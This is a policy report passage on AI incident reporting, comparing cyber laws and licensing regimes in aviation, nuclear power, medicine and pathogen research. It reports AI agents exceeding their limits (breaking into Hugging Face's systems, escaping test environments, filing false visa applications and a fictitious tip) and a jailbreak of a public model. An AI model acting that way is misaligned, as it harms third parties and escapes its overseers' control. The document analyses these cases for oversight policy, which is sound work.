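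The European Union combines reporting with security requirements. Its NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cyber risks and to report significant incidents in stages. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes both duties on makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties were due to apply from September 11, 2026, but most of its security requirements start in December 2027. Unlike the Chinese rule, it requires makers to report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it. This limit reduces the risk but does not remove it, because an official database of unrepaired flaws is still a valuable target for spies.

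| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Mainly larger companies in 16 critical sectors, under the 2024 proposal | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | Not yet in force |
| SEC rule | Listed companies | The company's decision that an incident is material | Four business days | December 2023 |
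| TSA pipeline directives | Operators of critical pipelines | Identifying an incident | 24 hours, originally 12 | May 2021 |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report in a month | National laws due October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Becoming aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | September 2026 |

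In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability when they voluntarily share technical signs of an attack with one another or with the government. The law expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later (JD Supra, *On the Sixth Day of Data*, 2025). It may lapse again when its latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill, ends on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

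The House has voted to renew the cyber information-sharing law until 2035 as part of its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations support the renewal, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, homeland security committee chair Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Another temporary funding bill could extend the law again, but CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that lawmakers had not agreed on one by the end of November.

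### What carries over to AI

Kesari's finding about regulators is encouraging for AI, because most AI incident laws send reports to an authority. Keeping those reports confidential, as California does, may lose little, since the evidence that publicity disciplines companies is weak. But confidentiality makes the authority's own work more important, and an office that only stores reports can't be expected to achieve what an investigating regulator did. This is a reason to favour proposals like Representative Moran's, which would give the recipient power to demand records.

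Report volume should be a smaller problem for frontier AI, because the United States has only a handful of frontier developers, whereas CISA has to prepare for reports from hundreds of thousands of organisations. The number of reports could still grow, however, since a single developer may run thousands of agents. Kesari's warning about low-risk breaches concerns letters to consumers, not reports to specialists, so it is a poor argument against reporting AI near misses. CIRCIA's delay is a more useful warning, because Moran's bill would likewise leave an agency to decide whom it covers. The bill sets a deadline for that decision, but the agency could miss it, as CISA missed its own.

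Breach notification is useful in large part because people can act after a theft, as when banks cancel 56 million payment cards. It helps less when a model's weights are stolen, because nobody can cancel the copy. Prompt notice is more useful when an AI agent breaks into another company, because the victim can change its passwords and close the route the agent used. But the company that must report is then the one whose system caused the damage, so its lawyers have even more reason to limit written findings than lawyers for a company attacked by criminals. China's rule also matters here, because a report explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and retraining a model may take longer than repairing ordinary software.

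The pipeline directives are a good precedent for rules on protecting model weights, because an inspector can test whether separate networks, access controls and monitoring work while leaving the methods to the developer. The directives are a worse precedent for rules on how AI systems behave. TSA could rewrite its directive around results because it could say what a secure pipeline should be able to do, whereas regulators have no comparable agreed standard for how an AI system should behave.

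It will also be harder to find out whether AI rules work. Romanosky and colleagues could compare 50 states and had a record of identity theft that didn't depend on companies' reports. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used another independent measure, reconstructing when 213,810 companies had updated their web servers. There are few frontier developers, and most of their security work happens out of public view, so researchers will have a small sample and no outside record unless regulators or auditors collect one.

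## How do aviation, nuclear power, medicine and biological research combine reporting with licensing?

Most companies subject to cybersecurity laws need no licence to operate, but airliners, nuclear reactors, medicines and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens need official approval in advance. The people who make or run them must also report what goes wrong. The regulator can then amend or withdraw the approval, and can use the reports to find problems that the approval process missed.

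Ortega compares AI's worst cases with those of aviation, nuclear power and pathogen research, and concludes that these sectors' incident rules are promising templates for AI. Similar death tolls alone don't establish this, because industries with equally bad worst cases can still differ in how often warning signs precede a disaster, or in whether anyone can withdraw a faulty product.

### Aviation

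An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the agency's safety standards. Some of these standards require tests with a clear pass mark. For example, the manufacturer must show that everyone on a full aircraft can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the emergency exits. The FAA also licenses airlines, pilots and mechanics.

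Once an aircraft is in service, its operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain other dangerous events, such as a fire in flight. The manufacturer must tell the FAA about certain serious defects within 24 hours of establishing that they exist. The NTSB investigates but cannot regulate. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim suggest that this lack of regulatory power makes companies more willing to take part in its investigations. Within days of an accident, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive that requires every operator of the aircraft model to inspect it, repair it or fly it differently.

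Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can also report mistakes and hazards to the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), even if nobody came to harm. NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to enforce its rules unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or licence suspension for anyone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other in the previous five years.

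The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but it has proved hard to copy. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar scheme, also run by NASA, according to Wei and Heim. They doubt that the model suits AI, because developers compete fiercely and guard technical information, and because the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. The offer to waive a suspension appeals to pilots because they have a licence to lose, but AI engineers have no licence, so a scheme for them would need some other reward for candid reporting.

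### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some Boeing employees to confirm on its behalf that the company's work meets the standards. It approved the 737 MAX this way in March 2017. The approval amended a certificate from 1967, so the review concentrated on what Boeing had changed.

One change was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During flight testing, Boeing expanded MCAS so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and act at lower speeds. The software relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airlines must give, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

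In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots nine days later. In December its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 MCAS contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

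Approval failed because the FAA depended on the manufacturer for its knowledge of the design, and the manufacturer did not tell it about a late change. The response to the first crash also failed, even though the FAA knew of the crash immediately and had estimated the danger before the second one. A notification duty can therefore inform a regulator without ensuring that it acts.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring aircraft makers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and by giving the FAA a say in which of their employees act on its behalf. A reviewer of AI models would probably depend on developers at least as much as the FAA depends on aircraft makers, since developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. The reviewer would need to test the version that the public will use. Representative Gottheimer's bill addresses this by sending substantially modified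 models back to the NSA, but someone still has to decide which changes are substantial, and the developer will know about them first.

### Nuclear power

A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both to build a nuclear power plant and to operate it. The applicant must analyse the accidents the plant should be able to withstand. The operating licence lasts up to 40 years, is renewable, and sets technical limits on how the operator may run the reactor.

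The operator must also protect the plant against the "design basis threat", which the NRC defines. It covers vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and assault by a well-trained, armed group that may have an insider's help. The full details are secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack tests whether the plant's guards can stop such a group.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for AI, each company names the attackers its defences should withstand. A government that copied the nuclear model would name them itself and then test the defences. However, nuclear operators do not have to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's responsibility. With the same exemption, AI companies would not have to defend against the most capable thieves of model weights, the intelligence services that RAND places at its highest security level. A nuclear-style rule for AI would therefore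 have to specify how much of the defence against foreign states the government should provide.

Nuclear operators must report a declared emergency to the NRC within an hour. They have four or eight hours to report less serious events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown, and generally 60 days to follow up with a written account. The short deadlines allow the NRC to respond before anyone knows the cause.

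A fast report is of little use if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered before the reactor's core was damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it did not send them in time. In March 1979 a very similar accident partly melted the core of another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Warnings also failed to pass between teams at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

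After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the industry founded an institute to share lessons among plants. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, arguing that slow licensing reviews had held back construction.

### Medicine

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective. High-risk devices such as pacemakers also need approval before sale.

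Trials miss rare harms because too few people take part. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including a case. Regulators therefore also need reports from ordinary use. A manufacturer has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction, while doctors can generally choose whether to report. The FDA can respond by requiring a new warning or further studies, or by withdrawing approval. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) shows how often medicines reach the market before anyone recognises a serious problem.

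Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had entered a voluntary reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was only slightly lower, at 85%, in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still calls under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems.

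These figures show that a count of reports is a poor measure of how much harm has occurred. A handful of reports about an unusual reaction can still be enough to start an investigation, so the figures don't mean that regulators overlook 94% of dangerous drugs. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee honest reports either. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

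Voluntary reporting can work far better in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. This is probably because a bird strike is easy to recognise and several people may see the damage, whereas a drug reaction can look like another symptom of the patient's illness. AI agents that break their limits are more like drug reactions, because their activity can pass for ordinary network traffic and go unnoticed for weeks, as the Medicare intrusion did.

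Approval also burdens companies, especially the first to offer a new kind of product. Using data on American approvals of medical devices from 1977 to 2007, Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first devices in new categories spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the next ones to enter. She roughly estimated that a delay of that length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found that first entrants had an advantage.

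The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval became faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that pioneers waited partly because the regulator had not yet decided what to ask for. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Frontier AI developers are mostly large, but a reviewer of their models would nearly always lack settled guidelines, as the FDA did with the first devices of each type.

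### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law stopped him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the rules that followed. From 1997, laboratories that shipped or received pathogens on an official list of "select agents" had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium. The CDC's list of laboratories was probably incomplete, because those that kept samples without shipping or receiving any had never needed to register.

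Congress closed this gap with laws in 2001 and 2002. To possess or use a select agent, laboratories must now register, accept inspections, and give access only to people who have passed a government security check. They must also report any theft, loss or release. Registration is required even if nothing has gone wrong, like a reporting duty triggered by training a large model.

Investigators in the anthrax case concluded that the spores had probably come from a federal laboratory, so in 2010 the government ordered stricter standards for the most dangerous agents, including continuing checks on trusted staff. That precedent suits AI companies because they also have to guard against insiders.

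Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories filed 727 reports, of which 639 concerned possible releases, 88 concerned losses and none concerned theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, during a shipment, although laboratories made 3,412 transfers in that period. This record is encouraging, but it does not prove that the rules deterred thieves. Few people may have tried to steal anything, and some thefts may have gone unnoticed, because a thief could take a tiny sample and grow more without leaving anything obviously missing. Similarly, a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place.

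Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure how much these laws hindered scientific research. They counted American research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and divided each count by the research funding for that pathogen. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not subject to the controls. The last column is calculated from their figures.

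| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not controlled) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on select agents had become two to five times more expensive. But funding per *Klebsiella* paper also rose, although no new security rules applied to that research. If the same general increase affected anthrax and Ebola research, the additional increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola.

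Even this smaller rise may have other causes. Morse points out that the study did not consider whether scientists had moved to more expensive research, such as animal experiments in high-security laboratories, or whether universities were charging more of the scientists' salaries to grants. Morse works for the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, so he has some stake in defending them, but his objections are sound. Federal spending on biodefence also rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase in money can by itself reduce papers per dollar, because new projects take years to produce results. Dias and colleagues could not match individual grants to papers, which would have helped to separate these effects.

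Interviews suggest that the biosecurity laws made research more expensive, but nobody has established by how much. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, an Army virologist said that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010, although the Army had added rules of its own. Other researchers said that money went to guards and cameras and that paperwork doubled the time their work took.

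However, the numbers of papers and authors in the field grew after 2002, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that the feared mass exodus of scientists never happened. More authors left the field than left *Klebsiella* research, but work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

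The direct cost of compliance would matter less to AI companies. Brickley, in *Sweeping controls on select agents*, reported official estimates that each institution would spend between $23,400 and $730,400 on compliance in the following year, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model. Delays in clearing staff could hurt developers more, particularly if specialists from abroad had to wait longest.

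### How well the comparisons fit AI

The table compares the four sectors with frontier AI on the points that most affect whether their rules would transfer.

| Sector | How often incidents occur | Can the product be recalled? | How fast it changes | Agreed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Minor events are common, crashes rare | Yes, regulators can ground a fleet | A design can fly for decades | Yes, many with pass marks |
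| Nuclear power | Minor events are routine, severe accidents very rare | A plant can shut down, but a release of radiation is irreversible | Reactors run for decades | Yes, for equipment and defences |
| Medicine | Adverse reactions are common | Unsold stock yes, doses already taken no | An approved drug stays largely the same | Yes, clinical trials |
| Dangerous pathogens | About 100 reports a year, no reported thefts in 2004–2010 | No, once stolen or released | New agents emerge and synthesis methods improve | For laboratory security |
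| Frontier AI | Several public cases in 2026, true number unknown | Hosted models yes, copied weights no | New models every few months | For network security, but disputed for model behaviour |

Incident reporting is most useful where small failures are common and resemble the large ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law like California's S.B. 53, which mostly requires reports only after an injury, excludes most of the useful evidence. The agent escapes of 2026 fit that pattern better than theft of model weights does. Weight theft is closer to pathogen theft, for which years of reports recorded no cases that anyone could learn from.

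The same division affects what a regulator can do after a report. A developer can switch off or restrict a model that runs on its own servers, so an order like an airworthiness directive could work, and could cover other developers' models with the same weakness. Copied weights, like an escaped pathogen, can multiply beyond anyone's control. The sensible precedents for protecting weights are therefore the select-agent and nuclear rules, under which inspectors check access and physical security while the dangerous material is still in one place.

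Comparisons between these fields and AI are weakest on speed. Boeing could amend a certificate from 1967 because the basic aircraft had changed slowly, and the FDA reviews a drug knowing that patients will take the same compound for years. If pre-release review delayed an AI model by 7.2 months, as Stern found for pioneering devices, competitors might overtake the model before its release. Gottheimer's 60-day limit avoids this but leaves far less time for testing. Lists of regulated items can become outdated even in fields that change more slowly than AI. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticises the select-agent programme for covering whole genomes while leaving out shorter genetic sequences that could be dangerous.

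Amodei's proposal for aviation-style testing depends most on the last column. An evacuation drill has a pass mark that Boeing and the FAA both understand, and a clinical trial measures an outcome that doctors already care about. Regulators still lack such a test for the behaviour of AI models. Stern's finding about guidelines suggests that regulators should publish the tests and pass standards before making approval compulsory, so that the first developers to apply do not have to wait while the regulator decides what to require.

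## How could notification duties for AI backfire?

A notification duty relies on companies to report their own incidents, even though doing so usually harms them in some way. A badly designed duty can lead companies to monitor their models less, or punish those that report while others keep quiet. It can also overwhelm officials with minor reports, or collect information that helps attackers.

### When silence is cheaper

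Suppose a firm has found an incident and weighs only money. It will report if:

cost of reporting < chance of exposure × added penalty for silence

The cost of reporting is everything the firm loses by coming forward, including lawyers' fees, lawsuits and lost customers. The chance of exposure is the probability that somebody else reveals the incident. The added penalty for silence is everything the firm loses because of that exposure.

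Suppose reporting an incident costs a firm $5 million and an unreported incident has a 20% chance of being exposed. Reporting is cheaper only if the added penalty for staying silent exceeds $25 million. California's S.B. 53 caps its fine at $1 million per violation, so a firm that fears only one such fine expects to lose $200,000 by staying silent. Better detection can't change its decision, because even certain exposure would cost it only $1 million, which is less than the cost of reporting.

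The table adds other pressures. The fines come from S.B. 53 and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, and the other figures are invented. Reporting costs $5 million in every row.

| What the firm fears | Chance of exposure | Added penalty | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine | 20% | $1 million | $0.2 million | Silence |
| The same fine, with a likely whistleblower | 60% | $1 million | $0.6 million | Silence |
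| The fine and $15 million in lost reputation | 20% | $16 million | $3.2 million | Silence |
| The fine, lost reputation and a likely whistleblower | 60% | $16 million | $9.6 million | Reporting |
| The fine, lost reputation and $10 million from officials' distrust | 20% | $26 million | $5.2 million | Reporting, narrowly |
| 30 days of maximum fines under Moran's bill | 20% | $60 million | $12 million | Reporting |

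Whistleblowers make exposure more likely, so they matter most when a developer has a lot to lose from it. They are especially important when the victim can't report the incident. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that some organisations targeted by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models never noticed. However, CNA reports that independent researchers sometimes find such cases before the developer discloses them.

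The effect of reputation is harder to judge. Home Depot's customers did not visibly leave after its breach, but a frontier developer may depend more on a few large customers, including governments. It also deals with the same officials repeatedly, so if they catch it hiding one incident, they may doubt its next safety claim and demand more records. A company that expects officials to treat it badly whatever it does has less reason to protect its reputation with them.

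Real companies also consider their legal duties and the safety of others. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic itself told the government about its model's visa applications, although it is doubtful that any law required this. The calculation is most useful for predicting what a reluctant company would do.

### Companies that look less hard

A company can also avoid finding incidents. Suppose searching old logs would cost $1 million and reveal an incident that would cost $5 million to report. The company saves $6 million by not searching, and if the reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, it has not broken the reporting rule.

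The same problem affects duties based on risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what its assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. S.B. 53's periodic summaries have this weakness.

The obvious remedy is a law that sets minimum monitoring requirements, such as how long developers must keep agents' logs, which network alerts a person must review and how often staff must search for past incidents. This might have shortened the delays in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, but it would have helped less with Hugging Face, where OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and failed to connect them. Moran's bill would start the notification deadline at "reasonable belief", but that does not make anyone begin an investigation.

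Someone also has to check that companies comply with a monitoring requirement. The auditors that signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire could do this. According to CNA, the companies will announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. A monitoring rule should cover such controls. However, PYMNTS notes that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Without oversight by officials, a company could choose a lenient auditor and ignore the auditor's findings.

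Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer that searches thoroughly does not suffer for each problem it finds. They cite the research group METR, which argues that regular reports also avoid the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. Combining reports suits minor events, but anonymity offers little protection when there are so few frontier developers. A company whose servers an AI agent has entered also needs to be told sooner than a quarterly summary would allow.

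### Candid companies that suffer for it

Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. In response to Anthropic's disclosures in October, the task force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, and its chairman, Jay Clayton, demanded immediate and full transparency from the company, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Some of the criticism was fair, because the Philadelphia police had learned of the false tip months late. But a developer that had never searched its logs would have avoided this criticism.

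Hoefer observes that a useful incident report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what the engineers knew at the time. Investigators need those facts to prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove negligence. For this reason, lawyers already discourage companies from putting findings in writing after ordinary data breaches.

On November 13, 2026, the administration's task force tried to make reporting less risky by issuing a statement that encouraged regulatory agencies to be lenient for at least 12 months. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, quotes the task force's concern that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing". He supports short-term leniency because he thinks it would be perverse to punish companies for defences that were adequate until AI made attacks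 cheaper and faster.

Accounts differ on who would benefit from the liability relief. Uren and Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, both describe relief for organisations that fall victim to AI-powered attacks. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg's account from an unnamed official, says the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents. In a case like the July breach, Hugging Face, as the victim, would qualify under the first description, but OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, might qualify only under the second. The first description is better supported, because Uren quotes the statement directly and Geller's quotation concerns organisations that recently had reasonable protections.

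Agencies can also decline the request. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the task force and attended the meeting. Yet Shorouk News reports that, shortly after companies signed the accord, the FTC took steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety. None of these accounts says that the FTC has agreed to hold back.

Private lawsuits are the largest gap, because an agency's decision not to act doesn't take away other people's right to sue. Customers could still sue a company that lost their data, a business could sue the developer whose agent broke into its servers, and investors could claim that executives had concealed a risk. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls for Collective Action as AI Changes the Threat Landscape* predicts that class actions will become more common as AI-powered attacks increase. A request to federal regulators also would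 not bind state attorneys general.

Suppose that, of the $5 million cost of reporting in the earlier example, $1 million comes from regulators and $3 million from private lawsuits. If no regulator took action, reporting would still cost $4 million. Silence would remain cheaper, at $3.2 million, for the firm that fears California's fine and lost reputation but no whistleblower. Protection from private lawsuits as well would reduce the cost of reporting to $1 million, and the firm would then choose to report.

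Congress could provide that protection through a statutory safe harbour, but if reporting an incident cancelled all liability, Hugging Face could not recover its losses from OpenAI, and developers would have less reason to prevent the next breach. A narrower safe harbour would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself while letting them prove their case from logs and witnesses. Companies would still fear lawsuits, but they would have less reason to keep the report vague. The protection should also depend on prompt reporting, or a company could wait to report until a journalist called and still be protected.

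Another remedy is to keep the people who study incidents separate from those who impose penalties. Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) and Ritchie Torres (D-New York) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. It would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents. The board would have no enforcement powers and would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would investigate only incidents that a majority of its members chose, so it would not replace a duty to report the rest.

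A committee advising India's government proposed a similar separation in 2025. Officials would use its AI incident database to reduce harm, not to penalise those who reported. Such a promise is credible only if enforcement agencies can't obtain the reports some other way. Limiting a body to learning from reports also means giving up the enforcement powers that seem to have made breach notification more effective, unless another agency can still build a case from its own evidence.

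### Too many reports, and the dispute over near misses

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad triggers for notification can make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. If definitions are vague, each company will also interpret them differently, and officials won't be able to compare the reports.

Even a notification duty that covered only a handful of companies could overwhelm a small office, because AI agents could generate so many reports. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. At that rate, a developer would have 1,900 cases over 1,000 runs. This figure is only an illustration, since the ten runs may have been unusual.

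The Forum already runs the kind of voluntary channel it prefers for near misses. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures or examples that outsiders could use to judge this.

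The Forum also worries that companies would share less with each other if telling another developer about a weakness triggered a legal duty to report. A law could avoid this by stating that hearing about another company's incident does not start a reporting deadline for the recipient. It should still require the company that had the incident to report it, or members could avoid reporting to the government by telling each other first.

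Hoefer gives the best reason to collect the near-miss reports that GovAI would make compulsory. They can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than what failed once in an accident. The Forum's channel reaches only some of those who could use that information. Its pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or likely victims such as Hugging Face, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

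A near miss usually leaves no victim to expose it, and neither mandatory reporting nor the voluntary sharing that October's federal guidance relies on solves this problem. If the chance of exposure is 2% and a report costs a company $100,000, the added penalty for concealment must exceed $5 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. A mandatory duty would therefore need auditors with access to logs, while a voluntary scheme would mostly collect reports from companies that were already willing to share them.

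GovAI has the stronger case on a short list of serious near misses, such as an agent reaching the open internet from a closed test or a credible attempt to steal weights. Developers could report these in regular batches unless someone outside the company was still in danger. The Forum's objection about volume is persuasive for other near misses. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, urges policymakers to tie cyber reporting to public policy purposes. The same test would help here, since officials have little reason to require reports of a type of near miss if they can't say what they would do with them.

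### Reports that help attackers

A full AI incident report could help attackers if it leaks, or if the receiving government misuses it, before the developer has fixed the weakness. The software flaw reports that China requires carry the same risk. Legal confidentiality rules do not stop a hacker or a corrupt official, so the agency must also protect its systems and limit who can read the technical details.

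A short first notice reduces this risk. Within 72 hours, the developer can say what kind of event occurred, whether it is continuing and who may be affected, without explaining how to repeat it. A full report can follow once the weakness is fixed. Arnold and Llerena recommend this sequence where rapid reporting would interfere with repairs. The CIRCIA rule for critical infrastructure likewise requires companies to update their first report as new information emerges, according to National Law Review.

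But a short notice can leave out what other developers need. If another company uses the same vulnerable software in its test environments, it needs enough detail to find the flaw before an agent or attacker does. Arnold and Llerena would let the government warn vulnerable companies directly. Officials could then send the details and a temporary fix only to those companies. The law should also set a deadline for the full report that applies even if repairs are unfinished. Otherwise, a company could postpone the report indefinitely by not fixing the flaw.

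Confidentiality can also keep outsiders from helping with an investigation. After the Hugging Face breach, academics and employees of rival developers examined the public facts and asked many of the questions that officials needed to answer. Arnold and Llerena doubt that an investigation would go as well without that discussion. Regulators could keep the technical details secret while publishing the type of incident, when it happened, when the company found it, and how far repairs have progressed. The dates would also show which companies take months to notice what their agents have done.

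## How could direct rules slow innovation or weaken security?

A direct rule can cause harm even when the company complies immediately. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within five hours, the company had cut off every customer, including organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software before hackers did. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

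### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. They were built on the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5, which anyone could use, blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it.

Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said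 that officials called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details, while an official said that officials had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

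The letter gave a different reason from the jailbreak. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Yet the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Herrera and Nolan also relay reports that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China, to a government-approved list of 111 trusted Mythos users. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak (Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation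 of the risks, not on a phone call, and that it had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after June 26, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the order.

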